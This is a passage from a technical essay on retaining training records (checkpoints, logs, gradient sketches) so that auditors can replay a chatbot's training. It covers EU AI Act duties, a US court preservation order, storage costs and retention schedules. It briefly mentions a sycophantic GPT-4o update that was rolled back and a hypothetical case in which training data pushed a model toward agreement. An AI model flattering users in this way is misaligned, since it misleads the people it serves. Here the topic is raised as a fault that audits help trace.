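| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53, Annex XI) | Training process, type and origin of data, computation used | Kept up to date; Article 53 sets no fixed period | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before then |

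An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the original Act's dates for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

None of these duties expressly covers the order of examples, random seeds, optimizer state or gradients. An operating log might record that the hypothetical chatbot answered a question on day 230, but not which conversations had changed its weights. In the technical documentation, the developer could truthfully write that it trained the model on filtered user conversations, but that description is far too general to replay the training. The Act also leaves the GDPR in force, so a duty to describe the training data does not give a developer general permission to keep every conversation.

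### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can override a deletion schedule at short notice. In May 2025, in the copyright case brought by The New York Times, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or privacy law required it. OpenAI, which normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

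OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. The logs it had already saved remained available for the case, and a narrower duty continued for accounts the Times had identified. In a separate dispute over evidence, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

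A US court order is not an obligation under EU or national law for the purposes of Article 17, so a developer with European users would need another ground for keeping their data, such as the exception for legal claims. The developer should therefore be able to hold some records without stopping every deletion. The invented developer could move the affected conversations to a separate store, close that store to training and product staff, and log the hold's scope, start and end. When the hold ends, the software should carry out the postponed deletions automatically.

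## Choosing what to keep within a storage budget

Some of the records described so far take up thousands of times more space than others. In a year, the invented model trains for 365,000 steps, on 23.36 million microbatches and 186.88 million occurrences. These counts determine the size of each record.

### A year of records

| Record | Calculation | Size | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
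|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbatch log | 23.36 million × 32 bytes | 0.75 GB | $0.17 | $0.01 |
| Example identifiers | 186.88 million × 16 bytes | 3.0 GB | $0.67 | $0.04 |
| Probabilities of reply tokens | 186.88 million × 300 × 4 bytes | 0.22 TB | $50 | $3 |
| Text, as tokens | 186.88 million × 2,000 × 4 bytes | 1.5 TB | $334 | $20 |
| Gradient sketches | 186.88 million × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 1.5 TB | $342 | $21 |
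| One full checkpoint a day | 365 × 96 GB | 35 TB | $7,830 | $470 |
| One full checkpoint every 100 steps | 3,650 × 96 GB | 350 TB | $78,300 | $4,700 |

The prices come from Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, which lists single-region Standard storage at $0.000027397 per gibibyte-hour. A year has 8,760 hours and a terabyte is about 931 gibibytes, so a terabyte costs about $224 a year, or $13 in the Archive class. The table shows the cost of storing a full year's records for another 12 months. Storing those records during the year they accumulate costs about half as much.

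The sketches have 4,096 numbers for the whole model. Storing 32 by 32 numbers for each of 224 layers would take 86 TB, more than twice as much as the daily checkpoints.

Other providers charge similar amounts. Amazon charges $0.023 per GB-month for standard storage and $0.00099 for its deepest archive (Rojas, 2026, *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month*). Wasabi, a smaller provider, raised its base price to $7.99 per TB-month in July 2026. Prices may keep rising, because hard drives and solid-state drives have both doubled in price (Shanklin, 2026, *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*).

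Archive storage is cheap, but retrieving the data can be expensive. Rojas calculates that restoring an object from Amazon's deepest archive costs as much as storing it for 20 months. At Google's prices, retrieval costs as much as about 42 months of storage. Reading one 96 GB checkpoint from Google's archive costs $4.50, but reading a year of daily checkpoints costs about $1,600. Downloading them over the internet adds about $3,700, so an outside auditor should work where the records are stored to avoid that charge.

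Request fees can exceed storage fees if the software saves millions of small files. Writing each 8 kB sketch as a separate object would cost about $930 a year in request fees in Google's Standard class and $9,300 in its Archive class. AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page lists 40 KB of billable metadata for every object in the two slowest archive classes, which would make the sketches take up about six times as much billable space. The developer should bundle each day's sketches into a few large files. If each person's sketches are encrypted with a separate key, the developer can still delete one person's sketches by destroying that key.

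### What a replay costs

Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token. With 512 examples of 2,000 tokens, a step of the invented training takes

6 × 8 billion × 1.024 million ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁶ operations.

An H100 GPU can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Donaghy and colleagues measured 40.5% of that speed for ordinary PyTorch on a server with eight H100s. At that rate, a step takes about 121 GPU-seconds, and a day's training takes 34 GPU-hours. The eight-GPU server would finish the day's training in about 4 hours, but the earlier timings assumed a smaller system that needs the whole day.

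| Replay | Steps | GPU-hours | Cost at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,000 | 34 | $100 |
| Days 200 to 230, once | 31,000 | 1,045 | $3,100 |
| The whole year | 365,000 | 12,300 | $37,000 |

On these figures, keeping a year of checkpoints at 100-step intervals in Standard storage costs about twice as much as the training itself. The figures don't include the slowdown from making the arithmetic repeatable.

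Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps reduces the average distance to the first disputed example from 500 steps to 50, which saves about $46 of computation per investigation. The extra 315 TB costs $70,500 a year in Standard storage, so the developer would need more than 1,500 investigations a year to recover the cost. With Archive storage, it would need about 93 a year.

Keeping one checkpoint for a year costs the same as running 212 training steps in Standard storage, or 13 in Archive storage. For ten investigations a year, the earlier spacing formula, √(2sN/q), gives one checkpoint every 3,900 steps in Standard storage or every 960 in Archive storage. Daily checkpoints are therefore a reasonable default for the invented model, especially if most of them move to cheaper storage. Dense checkpoints are mainly useful when replay is only approximate, when many people need to check different steps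 at once, or when the developer needs an answer within hours.

### Four levels of record-keeping

A developer can choose among four levels of record-keeping, called here the order log, the searchable archive, daily replay and dense replay. Each level adds to the one before, except that more frequent checkpoints replace less frequent ones.

| Level | What the developer keeps | Storage for a year of records | Effect on training speed | Privacy |
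|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order log | Microbatch log, identifiers, seeds, daily state hashes, reasons for rejecting data | About 4 GB, under $1 | Very small | No text, but identifiers can show when someone used the model |
| Searchable archive | Also text, token probabilities, sketches and the weights at the end of each month | 3.6 TB, $810 | Extra work to compute the sketches | Holds conversations and data derived from them |
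| Daily replay | Also a full checkpoint every day, and software and hardware that repeat training exactly | 38 TB, $8,600 | Depends on the deterministic settings | As above, and auditors need the text of every replayed step |
| Dense replay | Also a full checkpoint every 100 steps, a hash at every step, and arithmetic that matches on other hardware | 354 TB, $79,000 | Five to seven times slower in OPEN-1B | Outside auditors need the text too |

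An auditor checking the hypothetical claim can use an order log to confirm that the 4,000 conversations entered training on day 200 through selection rule 8. If a user supplies a saved conversation and the developer still has the random number mixed into its hash, the auditor can also check whether that conversation was on the day's list. But the auditor can't use the order log to determine whether or how the conversations changed the model.

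A searchable archive lets the auditor look for causes. The sketches can show that the 4,000 conversations, taken together, probably pushed the model towards agreement, and the monthly weights can show roughly when its behaviour changed. But the auditor can't measure what would have happened without the conversations. The auditor also can't verify a sketch exactly, because monthly weights without optimizer state are not enough for exact replay.

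Daily replay is the first level at which the auditor can test the claim as written, by retraining from the end of day 199 with zero weight on the 4,000 conversations. The auditor can also compute MAGIC scores for short windows and check for undeclared training data in any period they replay. Replay can't show what users would have written to the altered model, and an auditor who doesn't trust the developer's machines may not be able to repeat the arithmetic on others.

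Besides checking attribution claims, an inspector could use the training records in Shavit's inspection scheme to determine how much computation a run used, whether its training text included code for cyberattacks, and what share of its steps used reinforcement learning.

Dense replay lets outsiders check single steps on their own hardware. For the invented model, a fivefold slowdown would add about 49,000 GPU-hours a year, or $148,000 at the assumed price, which is more than the cost of storage. OPEN-1B used data that its developers could publish, but a developer that trains on private conversations would have to give outsiders access to them, so few people could use the cross-hardware arithmetic it paid for. Dense replay is therefore a poor default for a chatbot, though it makes sense for a short, high-stakes stretch of training or for a model trained on public data.

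### A retention schedule

The invented developer can keep dense checkpoints for a week, then thin them out as they age. The following schedule assumes the developer can justify keeping text for 90 days and changes its data sources, filters or rewards about twice a month.

| Records | Age | What the developer keeps | Size at any time | Storage class | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Up to 7 days | Full state every 100 steps | 6.7 TB | Standard | $1,500 |
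| Checkpoints | 8 to 90 days | Full state once a day | 8.0 TB | Coldline | $390 |
| Checkpoints | 91 to 365 days | Weights once a week and before each change | 1.8 TB | Archive | $30 |
| Text, token probabilities, sketches | Up to 90 days | Everything except erased conversations | 0.8 TB | Standard | $180 |
| Order log and hashes | As long as the model is in use, if privacy rules allow | Everything | 4 GB per year of training | Standard | About $1 |

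The total is about 17 TB and $2,100 a year, before retrieval and request fees. Coldline is a Google storage class priced between Standard and Archive.

Changes to data sources, filters and rewards should take effect only at the start of a day's training. The previous day's final checkpoint then captures the model just before the change, and the software only has to exempt that checkpoint from thinning. If the change later turns out to have caused a fault, an investigator can compare the model before and after it and, while the training text is still stored, replay training from that checkpoint with and without the change.

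After 90 days, exact replay is no longer possible because the text is gone, so the optimizer state loses most of its value. If the software saves the weights and the optimizer state as separate files, it can delete the optimizer state and keep the weights, which still let an investigator find out when a behaviour appeared. A developer with a legal basis for keeping text longer should also keep the full state longer.

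If the developer deletes the sketches after 90 days, it can no longer search for older causes. It can keep part of this ability by adding up each day's sketches for each selection rule before deleting them. Each sum can still show that the conversations selected by one rule pushed the model in a particular direction. With 20 rules, a year of daily sums takes about 60 MB. Each sum should cover a large group of conversations, because a sum over only a few could reveal almost as much as the individual sketches.

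Minimum storage periods affect the choice of storage class. Google Cloud charges for at least 90 days in Coldline and 365 days in Archive, even if the customer deletes the data sooner. AWS has a 180-day minimum for its deepest archive. A checkpoint kept for only a week costs $0.41 in Google's Standard class but $1.29 in Archive, where Google bills for the full year. The developer should also check whether its storage has a soft-delete setting, which keeps deleted files recoverable for a time. Otherwise, an erased conversation could remain in the archive after the developer tells its author it is gone.

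When someone reports an incident, a hold should stop the automatic deletion of all existing records except those the developer must erase by law. On day 231 of the invented training run, the hold would preserve daily checkpoints and text from about day 141 onwards, including the state at the end of day 199. Without the hold, the text from day 200 would expire on day 290, possibly before the investigator has finished the month-long replay and a second auditor has repeated it. New records can follow the normal schedule unless the investigator asks for them. Each hold should have a review date and a named person who can end it, because records under a forgotten hold would be kept indefinitely instead of for 90 days.

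### Small adapters and very large models

Checkpoint size depends on the number of weights that training changes, while log and text sizes depend only on the data. The table compares the invented model with two variants that use the same data. One trains a 40-million-weight adapter on top of the frozen 8-billion-weight model, and the other trains all the weights of a model 100 times as large.

| Weights trained | One full checkpoint | Daily for a year | Every 100 steps for a year | GPU-hours to replay one day |
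|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million (adapter) | 0.48 GB | 0.18 TB | 1.8 TB | About 22 |
| 8 billion | 96 GB | 35 TB | 350 TB | 34 |
| 800 billion | 9.6 TB | 3,500 TB | 35,000 TB | 3,400 |

For the adapter, a year of checkpoints at 100-step intervals takes about as much space as the text, so the developer has little reason to save less often. The developer could also save the state at every step from day 200 to day 230, which would take 15 TB, and run MAGIC without recreating any states. Using an adapter reduces computation much less than storage, because each step still has to pass the text through the frozen model. The developer also has to keep one exact copy of that model.

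For the largest model, daily checkpoints in Standard storage would cost about $780,000 a year, but replay also becomes 100 times more expensive. Checkpoint size and computation per token both grow in proportion to the number of weights, so the best spacing in steps stays the same. Larger models usually train on more tokens per step, which makes each step more expensive to repeat and favours saving more often. Checkpoints should be further apart for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. If a model uses a tenth of its weights at a time, its checkpoints cost about ten times as much relative to its training.

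### Are the records worth keeping if few people use them?

Most of these records will probably never be used in a dispute. A developer could reasonably prefer to spend the money on testing each new version for harmful behaviour, and search the training text when something goes wrong. Scoring all the invented model's daily checkpoints on 500 prompts takes about 5 GPU-hours, or $15 at the assumed price, and OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens in seconds.

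Behavioural tests are the right tool for deciding whether to release or withdraw a version. OpenAI could roll back its sycophantic GPT-4o update without knowing which data had caused the problem. But a test that finds a fault doesn't identify the training data behind it and can't show whether excluding some of that data would prevent the fault from returning. Testing a past version also requires its weights, so finding out when a behaviour began depends on saved checkpoints.

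Text search looks for a passage that resembles or supports an output, and such passages can be hard to find. For *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues created 3,537 articles about invented subjects, along with decoys that covered the same topics but lacked the facts needed for an answer. The best of seven retrieval methods placed the right article in its top ten results 35.0% of the time, and a ranker trained for the task did so 52.2% of the time. These figures are averages over nine models and five ways of asking, four of them modelled on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so ordinary questions may be easier. Finding the right article would still not show whether the model would have behaved differently without it.

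The objection holds for dense replay. The hypothetical developer would need implausibly many investigations to justify keeping a year of checkpoints at 100-step intervals, and the slowdown would cost even more. The objection is much weaker for the retention schedule, which costs $2,100 a year, or about 6% of the assumed cost of training. If storage prices doubled, that share would be about 11%.

If the developer kept a full year of text but no checkpoints, testing the claim about day 200 would mean replaying the run from day 1, which adds 199,000 steps and about $20,000. The checkpoints in the schedule cost about $1,900 a year, so they would cover their cost if one such investigation came up every ten years. If the text expires after 90 days, the replay can't start from day 1, and the test requires a saved checkpoint.

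This calculation leaves out the engineers who build and maintain the system, the old hardware the developer may have to keep, and the harm from a leak of the archive. A small company could easily spend more on these than on storage. If the worst plausible fault in its model is a poor spelling suggestion, an order log and monthly weights are probably enough. A company whose chatbot advises people about their health has a much stronger reason to pay for daily replay, because it may have to show that removing certain data fixed a fault.
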